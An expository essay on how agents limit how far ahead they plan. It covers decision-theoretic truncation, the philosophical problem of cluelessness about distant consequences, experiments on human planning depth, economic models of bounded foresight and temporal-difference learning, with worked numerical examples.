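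An undiscounted agent can still ignore the later steps if both acts eventually lead to the same future. For example, the two courses of events, run side by side, might have at least a one in ten chance at each step of reaching the same state and staying together from then on. The chance that they still differ after t steps is then at most 0.9^t, and so is the expected difference in reward at that step. Adding up the differences from step H onwards gives at most 0.9^H / 0.1, the same figure as for a discount factor of 0.9. Fading effects can therefore limit the later differences as discounting does, but whether effects fade is a fact about the world that the agent has to find out.

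If the agent cuts every branch at the same depth, replacing the zero at the cut with any other constant gives the same ranking, since it adds the same amount to every act. An estimate that varies from state to state can do better. If each estimate is wrong by at most ε, consequences beyond the cut cannot reverse a lead of more than 2 × γ^H × ε. At γ = 0.99 and H = 100, estimates accurate to within 10 reduce the required lead from 37 to about 7.

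### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage used two proverbs to discuss truncation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). "Look before you leap", taken to its limit, means choosing a single policy for the rest of one's life that covers every possible situation, which Savage thought was right in principle but ridiculous in practice. "Cross that bridge when you come to it" means working on a problem small enough to make looking before leaping feasible. Savage called the simplified setting of such a problem a small world.

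A final outcome in a small world is the start of another gamble in the larger world. An analysis of the autumn animal might end at "enters winter fat" and "enters winter lean". In the larger world these endings are worth 0.96 and 0.60 expected offspring, because the animal must still survive and mate. The small world gives the right choice if its endings have the same values as in the larger world, but it can mislead an analyst who values them by something else, such as the animal's appearance. Savage could offer no general rule for drawing the boundary of a small world and left it to judgment and experience.

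The second proverb, about crossing a bridge when you come to it, is good advice only if today's decision leaves the later options open. A walker can put off choosing between two bridges as long as today's road leads to both. If it leads to only one, taking the road also settles which bridge to cross, so the walker has to give some thought now to what lies across the river.

### Branches that nobody can list

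A planner may also be unable to draw the full decision tree. The economist Hammond addressed this in a 2025 working paper, revised in 2026. He calls a decision tree "enlivened" when it gains branches that the agent had not included before, and he illustrates this with the story of Ulysses. The sailors who died on the Sirens' island had a tree with two branches: pass near the island and get home early, or go round it and get home late. The sorceress Circe told Ulysses of a further branch, on which sailors who hear the song stay and die. She then told him that he could plug everyone's ears with wax, and finally that he could leave his own ears open and have the crew tie him to the mast.

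The dead sailors' decision tree had no branch for the song, so they could not have foreseen the danger by changing the probabilities on the branches it did have.

Hammond concentrates on an agent that knows its decision tree may grow but can't say exactly how. An agent that could describe every missing branch could simply draw a larger tree, and theory could not help one that had no idea anything was missing. Hammond's agent can insert a chance event into an existing branch, leading with some probability to a continuation that it can't describe. It puts a subjective evaluation at the end of that continuation, a single number estimating what backward induction would have given had the agent been able to carry it out. It then continues the calculation as usual.

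One of Hammond's examples is an agency that considers deepening a village well but realises that this may draw water from under neighbouring villages. In invented figures, the deeper well is worth 10 and a rainwater tank is worth 8. The agency gives a probability of 0.1 to effects on the neighbours that it can't work out. If it values those effects at −5, the well is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5 and is still the better choice. At −15, the well is worth 7.5 and the tank is better. The choice switches at −10, but the agency can't tell from its decision tree whether the effects are better or worse than that. If the tank carried the same 0.1 chance of a surprise with the same value, that value wouldn't affect the choice and the agency could leave it blank.

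An agent can improve the number it assigns at a cut in several ways. A game-playing program can play many random continuations from the cut and average the results. A firm can study a few scenarios chosen for their relevance to the decision rather than their likelihood. Hammond grants that his account of rationality doesn't guarantee that the resulting evaluations are sound, just as standard theory doesn't guarantee that a person's probabilities are. An agent can therefore follow the procedure perfectly and still use foolish numbers at the cuts.

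The agent should also redraw the tree after each move, since the branches it didn't take no longer matter. Hammond gives the example of Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, who overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. Kramnik said afterwards that he had calculated the line five moves earlier and rechecked it after every move. Hammond suggests that he had become fixed on the old plan and failed to update his picture of the board.

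### Do remote effects fade?

Many moral philosophers face an extreme form of the problem because they reject discounting and hold that a death in a thousand years is as bad as a death today. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, which seems to require comparing whole futures.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore suggested a reason to ignore distant consequences. An act's immediate effects make a prominent difference to a small part of the world. He wrote that after enough time only trifling differences remain, spread over a wide area, and that most things of great value or disvalue are of the prominent kind. An obvious difference in the immediate effects would therefore probably settle which act is better. J. J. C. Smart made the claim more confidently in 1973, comparing remote consequences to "the furthermost ripples on a pond". Moore was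 mainly arguing that moral judgments could not be even probable unless someone established a claim of this sort.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that the effects of our acts do not fade over time. An MIT course handout, *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), sets out the reasoning. Many acts affect who will exist, and those people's acts and descendants have further effects, with no evident limit. The foreseeable consequences are a tiny fraction of the total. If rightness depends on the actual consequences, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. We obviously can tell, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

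Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), shows how a trivial act can change who is born. Someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them are then in slightly different places for the rest of the day, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is among the effects of stopping. The number of people affected rises with each generation.

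Moore's argument depends on the two courses of events merging again, as they did in the calculation, with a one in ten chance at each step. This may happen in a board game or a small machine. In Greaves's example, however, they move further apart, and the differences between one life and another are not trivial.

One reply to Lenman is to narrow the meaning of "consequence". In everyday speech, a chain of causes often ends where another person makes a free choice or a coincidence intervenes, so the deeds of a stranger's great-grandchild would not be consequences of stopping at the kerb. The MIT handout points out that this reply fits poorly with consequentialism, because consequentialists don't usually think it matters who or what started a harm. They give to famine relief whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine.

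Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, replies that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles people who believe in one. The comparison helps answer the claim that consequentialism is false, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose. Doubts about the future may change what that person should do, whereas doubts about the external world do not.

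### Cancelling in fact and cancelling on average

Greaves shows that the good and bad unforeseen effects will not literally cancel out, even roughly. If each unforeseen effect is like a coin toss that adds or subtracts one unit of value, the total follows a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, that distance is about 80 units.

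If helping the old lady has a direct value of 1 unit, there is about a 49.6 per cent chance that 10,000 such effects make helping worse overall. Lenman is therefore partly right, because nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping has the better actual consequences.

The expected value is another matter. Each toss has an average of zero, so 10,000 of them contribute zero on average, and helping remains better by exactly 1 unit in expectation. Greaves gives a general version that doesn't rely on coin tosses. Let E1 and E2 be two possible remote outcomes, for example that a certain dictator is or is not born in the next century. Helping might lead to E1 and walking on to E2, or it might be the other way round. If both arrangements have the same probability p, then together they add

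p × [U(E1) − U(E2)] + p × [U(E2) − U(E1)] = 0

to the expected advantage of helping. The dictator may be as terrible as one likes, since the terms cancel at any size.

The argument depends on the two probabilities being equal, and the only reason to think they are is that the agent has no more evidence for one arrangement than for the other. This reasoning uses the Principle of Indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence supports equally. Lenman, like other philosophers, rejects the principle because it gives contradictory results. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know only that each cover has a single colour. If we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a probability of one half. If we divide them into ten colours, including red, it gives red one tenth.

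Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Almost everyone accepts that a coin we know nothing about has an even chance of landing heads, and medical statisticians often start from evenly spread probabilities before they look at a trial's data. She admits that no one knows how to state the correct restricted principle. But for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an exactly matching story in which walking on does, and she finds it clear that the two deserve equal probabilities. This seems right, because swapping the two acts produces the pairs, whereas nothing picks out the proper list of possibilities in the book example.

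Lenman also asks why expected consequences should matter to someone who thinks that only actual consequences do. The answer that following expected value produces the best results is itself a claim about the distant future. The MIT handout suggests that expected value might instead be part of what makes an act right, whether or not following it produces the best results. An Effective Altruism Forum post also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* adds that high stakes nobody can foresee do not change ordinary expected-value verdicts. Saving a life today is no less valuable because other, unknown lives depend on the same act.

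In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) defends ordinary guidance on statistical grounds, arguing that we have reason to follow certain patterns of action because they tend to have better consequences. However, the evidence for these patterns comes from consequences that people have observed.

### A case without the symmetry

Charity evaluators have often ranked the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets, among the most cost-effective charities. Greaves explains that the standard calculation counted the deaths that the nets prevent among young children but left out the effect on population size. A child who survives may have children, and lower child mortality also changes how many children other parents decide to have. These effects might be larger than the benefit to the child, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good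 or bad.

Here the possible consequences of giving don't mirror those of not giving. Some arguments say the world has too many people and others say it has too few, but they rest on different evidence, and there is no agreed way of weighing them. The lack of a resolution alone doesn't justify assigning each side a probability of one half. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and the old lady's case simple cluelessness.

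Suppose a donation does 30 units of direct good, and its effect through population is either 100 units of good or 100 of harm. If the probability of harm is 0.5, the population effect averages zero and the donation's expected value is 30. At 0.65 the expected value is zero, and above that the donation does harm in expectation. A donor who can only place the probability between 0.4 and 0.8 can only place the expected value between +50 and −30. As in the well example, there is a branch the donor can't work out, which here is the population effect. A planner following Hammond would assign a number anyway, but the donor's evidence doesn't favour any particular number.

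Greaves considers what a donor with such a range should do. One rule permits any act that comes out best under at least one probability in the range, so the donor may either give or not give. She objects that this makes the donor's choice look like one between two identical tins of soup, which troubles nobody. A stricter rule permits only an act that is best under every probability, so here it permits neither. A third makes it indeterminate whether either act is permissible, and Greaves thinks this comes closest to explaining the donor's discomfort. She isn't sure the discomfort deserves an explanation, though. Taking a job or having a child involves conflicting arguments of the same kind, and most people use their judgment without feeling paralysed.

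The line between the two cases may also be less sharp than she suggests. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is therefore worse than she believes. Even the street case is not perfectly symmetrical. A child who sees somebody help may become a little more helpful, and there is no reason to expect the same if the child sees somebody walk past. That difference favours helping, but other differences might not.

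Exact symmetry matters because the distant stakes are so large. If the two arrangements in the dictator story differ in probability by δ, they add δ times the difference in value between the outcomes to the comparison. With a million units at stake and a direct benefit of 1, a δ of more than one in a million is enough to outweigh the direct benefit. Unforeseeable effects cancel when the evidence about them is perfectly balanced, but even a slight imbalance may make them outweigh everything else.

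### Heuristics for clueless agents

*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) argues that balanced evidence is rare even in trivial choices. Someone who gets up early will probably do more work, and more work has some slight chance of influencing later generations. Most people can list many such considerations on either side, and these are very unlikely to balance exactly. If long-run effects also make up most of the expected value of most options, as some philosophers argue, then nobody knows whether it is better to set an early alarm, and finding out would take years.

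The obvious solutions don't work, in their view. Gathering more evidence is itself an act with unknown long-run effects. If people assign precise probabilities to everything, their choice depends on whether getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe or sleeping in has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance, and they can't judge such differences. Treating probabilities below some threshold as zero has the same problem, because people can't tell whether a probability is below it.

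Thorstad and Mogensen therefore ask which way of deciding is rational, rather than which act is rational. A man who buys the best available shares because mysterious voices told him to, for example, has made the right purchase but decided irrationally. They think it is often fairly clear how to decide even when it is unclear what to do. A person with a billion dollars to give away should build detailed models of long-run effects. A person with five hundred dollars should hand the decision to a better-equipped organisation or, failing that, use rough models. A person in bed should think briefly about the day ahead and then decide whether to get up.

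Part of their case concerns the effort of thinking about distant consequences. A study that improves the use of the money by 1 per cent is worth up to ten million dollars to a donor giving a billion, and up to five dollars to a donor giving five hundred. This argument is sound within limits. It justifies ignoring the distant future, even if that future matters enormously, when thinking about it would take more effort than the likely improvement is worth.

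The rest of their case is that leaving information out can improve a decision even when thinking is free. Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

A model's bias is its tendency to miss in one direction, and its variance is how much its predictions change when it is fitted to new data. If a model predicts how many miles a car will last, adding the driver's weight hardly reduces the bias but raises the variance through overfitting. The danger of overfitting also favoured shorter planning horizons when data were scarce. Models of the far future need many variables like the driver's weight, and many assumptions, which nobody can check because nobody has observed how getting up early affects a later century.

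*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, objects that if the model leaves out important possibilities, as the dead sailors' tree did, variance is not the main danger. It also questions the examples, because intuitions about which ways of deciding work well over the very long run are unreliable.

The objection is strong. A rule that ignores the next thousand years makes no predictions about them, so its predictions have no variance, but its bias could be of any size. With cars, an engineer can compare a simple model with a complicated one on vehicles that have already broken down. We have no such test for the far future, so Thorstad and Mogensen's argument gives good reason to distrust elaborate forecasts but much less reason to think that the short-term choice is also better in the long run.

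## How far ahead people look

When a problem is only a few moves long, a psychologist can calculate the best answer and see who finds it. The most useful experiments rule out ignorance of the payoffs by displaying them all or training people until they know them. A poor choice must then come from how far ahead people looked, which possibilities they skipped, or how accurately they added up the payoffs.

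### Branches that people leave out

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave 46 volunteers a network of six states to move through. In each state, each of two keys always led to the same other state, and every move brought a gain or a loss, shown on screen as a symbol. On each trial, players had two to eight moves to earn as many points as possible, so they chose among 4 to 256 sequences. A few moves carried a large loss, which was 140 points for one group of players, 100 for another and 70 for a third. The largest gain was 140 points for every group.

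In one three-move problem, a player could take a sequence with a large loss, a gain of 140 and a loss of 20, or a sequence that avoided both large amounts and totalled −20. For players whose large loss was 140, the two sequences were equally good. For players whose large loss was 70, the sequence with the large loss totalled 50, which was 70 points better than avoiding it. These players took the large loss when the three moves were the whole problem. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain that followed it.

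Huys and colleagues suspected that people stop examining a branch of a decision tree when they meet a large loss on it. Leaving part of a tree unexamined is called pruning. To test for it, they fitted several models to people's choices. In 77 per cent of choices, a model that examines every sequence to the end gave the higher value to the move the person made. A better model assumes that the player stops looking with some fixed probability after each step and counts the rest of the branch as zero. On average, this multiplies each later reward by the chance of looking that far, so it works like a discount factor. An even better model uses one stopping probability for large losses and another for all other moves.

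Suppose a player stops looking ahead with probability 0.2 after an ordinary move and 0.6 after a large loss (the figures are invented). A path with a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 70, but the player values it on average at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14. The player values a path with two gains of 20 at 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36, and so takes that one. If the probability of stopping were also 0.2 after a large loss, the player would value the first path at −70 + 0.8 × 140 = 42 and would take it instead.

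In the fitted model, 40 of the 46 players were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. The tendency was stronger in people who reported more symptoms of low mood, though all the volunteers were healthy.

Loss aversion can produce the same choices as pruning. A player who ignores a gain of 140 behind a loss of 100 behaves like one who sees the gain but counts the loss as 240. Huys and colleagues therefore let the models weight gains and losses separately. People weighed a large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but this was too little to explain their choices, and adding pruning still improved the fit.

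The groups seemed to prune equally, since giving each group its own set of parameters did not improve the model enough to justify the extra complexity. Yet the 140-point group lost nothing by pruning, because an equally good path always avoided the large losses, while the 70-point group lost the most. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex, and compare it to the behaviour of pigeons that keep pecking a light that predicts food even when every peck cancels the food.

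### Looking further or checking more often

People don't prune in every task. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015) used a triangular lattice of disks that scrolled down a touchscreen. Players touched the bottom disk, then one of the two disks just above it, and so on for twelve rows. Larger disks earned more, from 1 to 81 points, so players could see the payoffs up to seven rows ahead. Each step to the left or right put some later disks out of reach.

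The researchers compared each player's score with the scores of simulated planners. Each planner found the best path over a set number of rows ahead and followed it for a set number of steps before recalculating. At the slow scrolling speed, people scored like planners that looked four rows ahead and recalculated at every step, and also like planners that looked five rows ahead but recalculated only every third or fourth step. At the fast speed, they matched planners that looked two rows ahead and recalculated at every step, or three rows ahead and recalculated as rarely as possible.

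This is what we would expect from someone with a fixed budget of additions. Looking five rows ahead means comparing 32 paths of five disks, which takes 160 additions. Spread over three steps, that is about 53 additions per step, not far from the 64 needed to look four rows ahead every time. These counts assume that the planner adds up every path separately. Paths in the lattice keep merging, so dynamic programming would need only about 30 sums for five rows, but Snider and colleagues found that the number of sums this method needs matched people's behaviour less well.

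Nobody can add 160 numbers in the second or so that players took between touches. Snider and colleagues suggest that the visual system takes in many disks at once. The budget of additions therefore describes how people balanced looking further ahead against recalculating, but probably not the mental process they used.

They also tested whether players simplified the task by chasing only the largest disks or avoiding the smallest. Players did neither consistently, and their choices reflected fine differences in size. This need not contradict the pruning result, because the lattice had no large losses that could have set off a reflex to stop looking ahead. Even the smallest disk earned a point, and players lost points only by missing a disk altogether. Only six people took part, after a full day of training, and two of them had co-written the paper.

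### Practice and time

Short laboratory problems limit how far ahead people can look, because they end after a few moves. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a board game without this limit. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions.

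Their model of a player first scores positions quickly by counting certain patterns of pieces and weighting each one. It then picks the most promising line of play, adds the possible next moves, scores the new positions and revises the values of earlier positions in the tree. It repeats this many times. The model drops moves that look bad, adds random noise to every score, and overlooks some patterns by chance, as an inattentive person would. They measure planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the finished tree.

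Thirty people played against computer opponents over five sessions, during which their fitted planning depth rose by about one move and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The weights players put on the patterns did not improve. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so they weren't looking further simply by taking longer.

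The result held outside the laboratory. Among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a mobile app, planning depth again rose with experience, and lapses of attention became less frequent. These players began with poorer pattern weights than the laboratory players, and their weights did improve.

Another thirty people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Fitted depth rose by roughly half a move from the shortest limit to the longest, but the players did not play any better. In the fitted model, they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search. It isn't clear why people would be less attentive with 20 seconds than with 5.

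### What choices can reveal about depth

In all these experiments, the researchers inferred depth from people's choices. They wrote a model with depth as one of its settings and looked for the depth that best reproduced those choices. A different model can therefore give a different depth for the same choices.

For four-in-a-row, the fitted depth was between 4 and 6 moves, more than players reported and more than earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons. Noise in the model builds up along each line of play, so the later moves of a "six-move plan" are very vague. The model also stops searching at random, often long after its choice has settled, whereas a person would probably stop sooner. When the researchers added a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. They can't tell from people's choices how soon people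 stop searching, but depth increased with practice under a range of stopping thresholds. The finding that practice deepens planning is therefore much more reliable than any particular estimate of depth.

The lattice experiment has the same difficulty. The average depth at the slow speed was 5.0 rows in one analysis and 3.3 in another, which used only the moves that matched a single simulated depth.

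Chess psychologists have an older reason for doubt, which is that a strong player may choose a good move by recognising a familiar formation, without searching at all. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses the four-in-a-row results as a contribution to the debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. If experts know a pattern that the model lacks, the model may reproduce their good moves only by searching deeper, and the researcher will mistake the experts' knowledge of patterns for deeper search.

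Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude this. But they found that their fits can distinguish search depth from pattern weights for the patterns in the model, and that depth still went with skill in several alternative versions. They also asked people to rebuild positions from memory, and better players were especially good at restoring the patterns that the model uses. They suggest that experts take in these patterns faster, so they can evaluate more positions per second and have time to search further. If this is right, recognition and search are compatible explanations of skill, because better recognition makes deeper search possible.

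Limited depth also has to compete with other shortcuts. Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, asked people to find a hidden exit in a maze in as few steps as possible. The exit was equally likely to be in any of the hidden squares, and players uncovered a whole room of squares when it came into view. The researchers modelled a limited horizon by discounting the later part of the search:

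cost of a room = s + p × e + γ × (1 − p) × (cost of the best room to try next)

Here s is the number of steps needed to see into the room, p is the chance that the exit is there, and e is the average remaining distance to the exit if it is there. With γ = 1, the formula gives the true expected number of steps. A lower γ gives less weight to what happens if the exit isn't in the room.

One maze separated the discounting model from the others. It had two rooms of the same size at the same distance, but one was compact and the other long, so a player who entered the long room could still be far from the exit. Suppose that each room is 5 steps from the start and 10 from the other, and that the average remaining walk is 1 step in the compact room and 4 in the long one. The expected number of steps, with later steps discounted by γ, is 5 + 0.5 × 1 + γ × 0.5 × 14 if the player tries the compact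 room first and 5 + 0.5 × 4 + γ × 0.5 × 11 if the player tries the long one first. Both come to 12.5 when γ = 1. At γ = 0.8 they come to 11.1 and 11.4, so a discounting player tries the compact room first and puts off the longer walk. In the experiment about 70 per cent of people did this, although the order made no difference to the expected number of undiscounted steps.

Results from other mazes were less clear. In an experiment with 116 people and mostly two-room mazes, the discounting model fitted best, far better than exact expected utility but only a little better than a one-step rule. In another, with 100 people and mazes of 4 to 10 rooms, planning models clearly beat one-step rules. But the best planning model in that comparison had no discounting, and instead assumed that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Kryven and colleagues do not say which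 model is best. Response times provided evidence separate from people's choices. People with a longer fitted horizon spent more time on their first decision in a maze and less on later ones, as one would expect if they had planned the later moves at the start.

### Limited foresight in economics

Economists have mostly assumed a limit on foresight and worked out what follows. In Philippe Jehiel's models of repeated games, each player forecasts a fixed number of coming moves and chooses the action that looks best over those moves. In his limited-horizon equilibrium, these forecasts are correct, so players make mistakes only because they don't forecast later moves.

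Diasakos (2009), in *Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems*, considers a fixed horizon too crude because the number of possibilities within it can vary enormously between problems. He lets the person choose how far to look, at a cost, and infers the cost from the choice. In one of his decision trees, a person who looks one step ahead can see that one option is worth 5 and another is worth 1, but only someone who looks four steps ahead can see that a third is worth 11.25. If a person takes the 5, Diasakos treats the 6.25 they give up as their implied cost of looking the rest of the way.

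Any mistake can be attributed to a cost of thinking, so Diasakos requires the cost to predict more than the mistake it explains. However high the cost is, some finite reward must be enough to make the person look further ahead, and a cost estimated in one problem should carry over to others of similar complexity.

John Hey and his co-authors asked the more basic question of whether people plan at all. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that turning left leads to a later choice between 10 and 0, and turning right leads to a later choice between 7 and 6. Someone who plans ahead will turn left, knowing they would then choose the 10. Someone who looks only at the average payoff in each direction will turn right, because 6.5 is more than 5. Hey's experiments used this kind of contrast, in which the later choice is obvious and a person's taste for risk doesn't matter. More than half of the participants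 did not appear to be planning, and practice did little to change this. The size of the decision tree is unlikely to explain the result, since there were only two choices to make. These participants apparently didn't consider their second choice when making the first.

Race games show how people may come to use a simple rule instead of looking ahead. In one such game, two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 18 can always win, because the opponent must move to 19 or 20. Leaving 15 guarantees that the player can leave 18 next, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier multiple of 3. In experiments with such games, players tend to notice the critical totals near the end first and work back to the earlier ones over repeated games. Once they see the pattern, they can follow the rule "leave a multiple of 3" with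 little foresight. Estimating depth from their choices would then overstate how far ahead they look.

### When further thought is worth the effort

Gabaix, Laibson and two co-authors proposed a theory of how people ration their thinking, called directed cognition. At each moment, a person considers a possible next step in their thinking as if it would be the last, estimates how much it might improve the decision, and compares this with the resources it would use. In their experiments, people had to spend money or scarce time to uncover payoffs. Where this theory and full rationality made different predictions, the theory matched people's behaviour better.

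Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, worked out a similar rule for decision trees. Their agent adds up the rewards along each path it has examined and uses a stored value, learned from experience, for everything after that. These values are uncertain. Examining a path one step further gives a better estimate of its worth, but this is useful only if it might change the agent's choice.

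Suppose the best path so far has an estimated value of 50, and one more step of thought shifts the estimate for any other path in either direction, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40. Examining a path estimated at 30 improves the decision by 7.9 points on average, because that path has a fair chance of overtaking the leader. Examining a path estimated at −50 improves it by only 0.08 points, because that path will almost never overtake. If a step of thought must gain at least 1 point to be worthwhile, the agent should examine the path at 30 and ignore the one at −50. A large loss at the start of a path lowers its estimate, so an agent following this rule prunes after large losses without needing a reflex to do so.

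The same rule predicts that people will look less far ahead when they are short of time, which agrees with the experiments on disks and four-in-a-row. But players in four-in-a-row searched more deeply with practice, and on the mobile app they did so even while their quick evaluations were improving. The rule predicts the opposite, because there is less to gain from looking further as stored values become more reliable. The theory can still fit these results if practice also reduces the effort of each step of thought, as van Opheusden and colleagues believe. The effect of practice would then depend on whether that effort falls faster than the benefit of looking further, which the theory alone doesn't determine.

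Looking as far ahead as possible can be a mistake even when thinking takes no effort. Snider and colleagues calculated what simulated planners would earn on their lattices. A planner that always looked five rows ahead, or to the end if that was nearer, earned 90 per cent of the maximum. One that varied its depth, often looking only one or two rows ahead in the early part, earned 93 per cent. The researchers found this schedule by trying every possible one, so a player could not have known it beforehand, but it shows that when planning has a cut-off, looking one row further ahead doesn't always help.

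A planner also has to choose between examining many first moves and following a few of them a long way. In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022) analysed an endless tree in which the planner can inspect a limited number of places before choosing a path. Each place is either good or bad, and their average value is zero. They found that it is generally best to inspect only a few places at each level and use the remaining inspections to go deeper.

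For example, a planner might have six inspections to spend on places that are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If it inspects six first moves, at least one is almost certain to be good, and the best has an expected value of about 0.97. If it instead inspects two first moves and two continuations of each, the best two-step path has an expected value of about 1.19. A planner that inspects only first moves can never expect more than 1, no matter how many it inspects, whereas good places further along a path add to the path's total.

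The exceptions are planners with very few inspections in a world where good places are rare, who do slightly better by searching broadly. The result also depends on some generous assumptions. An inspection reveals a place's expected reward without error, however far away it is, and the planner must allocate all the inspections before learning any results. Jiang and colleagues' work on planning horizons supports shallow plans when a planner's knowledge of later steps comes from scarce data. People can also change direction as they think, which Sezener and colleagues' model allows. The theory therefore shows that deep and narrow thinking can be efficient, but it doesn't establish whether people's actual thinking is efficient.

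### Efficient shortcuts and plain mistakes

Someone who stops thinking ahead early to save effort may make the same choice as someone who does so by mistake. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the value of thinking further and see whether people adjust how far ahead they look.

In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues studied two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times. They used the chess program Stockfish to compare the moves that look best one move ahead and fifteen moves ahead. In one position these were the same move, so looking further ahead gained nothing. In the other, looking further ahead led to a different move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

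Players with more time on the clock thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much larger in the position where thinking helped. Their moves also improved with more time in that position, up to a point, but not in the other, where there was nothing to find. Weaker players improved the most, since stronger ones already moved well in the fastest games. This is good evidence that people put their effort roughly where it is useful. However, it comes from only two positions, and players choose their own time limits, so people in slow games may differ from those in fast ones. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that earlier work across many positions had found the same link between thinking time and its benefit, and that the link was stronger among better players.

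It is harder to judge whether pruning after large losses is a sensible way to save effort. If it is, people should prune less when pruning hurts their results more. Sezener and colleagues describe the six-state experiment as showing this, because players avoided the best sequences less often when the large loss was smaller. Huys and colleagues had already offered another explanation. A loss of 70 lowers a path's total less than a loss of 140 does, so a player with the same tendency to stop looking will still take the path more often. Their model reproduced the difference in choices with a single set of stopping tendencies for all three groups.

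Huys and colleagues make a slightly stronger case on this point. They fitted their model to individual choices, while Sezener and colleagues simulated an agent and compared its general pattern with people's. That agent also found the best two-move sequences more often than people did. With only four sequences to check, saving effort does not explain well why people missed the best one. However, each group had only about fifteen people, so a modest difference in pruning between the groups could easily have gone undetected.

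A much clearer result from the same experiment concerns one of the six states, where a player could either lose 20 and then collect the large gain on the following move, or gain 20 at once. With at least two moves left, people rightly accepted the loss about 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, the large gain was out of reach, and the choice was simply between losing 20 and gaining 20. People still chose to lose 20 about 40 per cent of the time. Looking further ahead could not have helped them, and comparing two symbols on a screen takes almost no effort. They seem to have been drawn to a state that had usually led to a large gain, even though they could no longer collect it.

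Diasakos's condition suggests a more decisive experiment on pruning itself. Researchers could keep the large loss fixed and steadily raise the gain that follows it for the same players, making sure they know the payoffs. Players who prune to save effort should start looking past the loss once the gain is big enough. If they stop at the loss just as often however large the gain becomes, their pruning is a reflex.

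## How learning carries distant value back to present choices

In Huys's six-state experiment, the people who gave up 20 points on their last move were apparently relying on a stored value that was out of date by then. With more moves left, players could use the same value to make the right choice without looking further ahead.

Acting on a present signal will therefore serve an agent's long-range utility if the signal is a good value function. An agent that can't calculate a value function by backward induction can learn one from experience.

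### Value moves back one state at a time

In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state. After every step it compares its estimate for the state it has just left with what it has found since, which is the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the new state:

prediction error = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

The agent then adds the prediction error, multiplied by a learning rate between 0 and 1, to the old estimate. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the new figure, and a rate of 1 replaces it entirely. The formula resembles the Bellman equation, but it uses the one step that happened instead of an average over all possible steps, so the agent doesn't need to know their probabilities.

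Suppose an agent passes through five states in order, A, B, C, D and E, and receives its only reward, 1, on leaving E. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and every value estimate starts at 0. On the first run, the estimate for E is still 0 when the agent leaves D, so only the estimate for E changes, to 1. On the second run, the agent moves from D to E, which it now values at 1, and the estimate for D becomes 0.9.

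| After run | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After the fifth run every prediction error is zero, so the estimates stop changing. They equal the values backward induction would give, although the agent never considered more than one step at a time.

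The agent has to go down the chain often enough to learn its value. Suppose A also has an exit that gives a reward of 0.5 immediately. The chain is worth 0.656 from A, so it is the better choice, but an agent that has never tried it values it at 0. If the agent always picks the option with the higher estimate, it will take the exit every time and never learn that the chain is better, so it must sometimes choose an option that looks worse.

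Animals may learn in a similar way. Neuroscientists have long thought that brief bursts of firing by midbrain dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal observes and the one it expected (Gershman, 2017).

### Why delay and noise make learning slow

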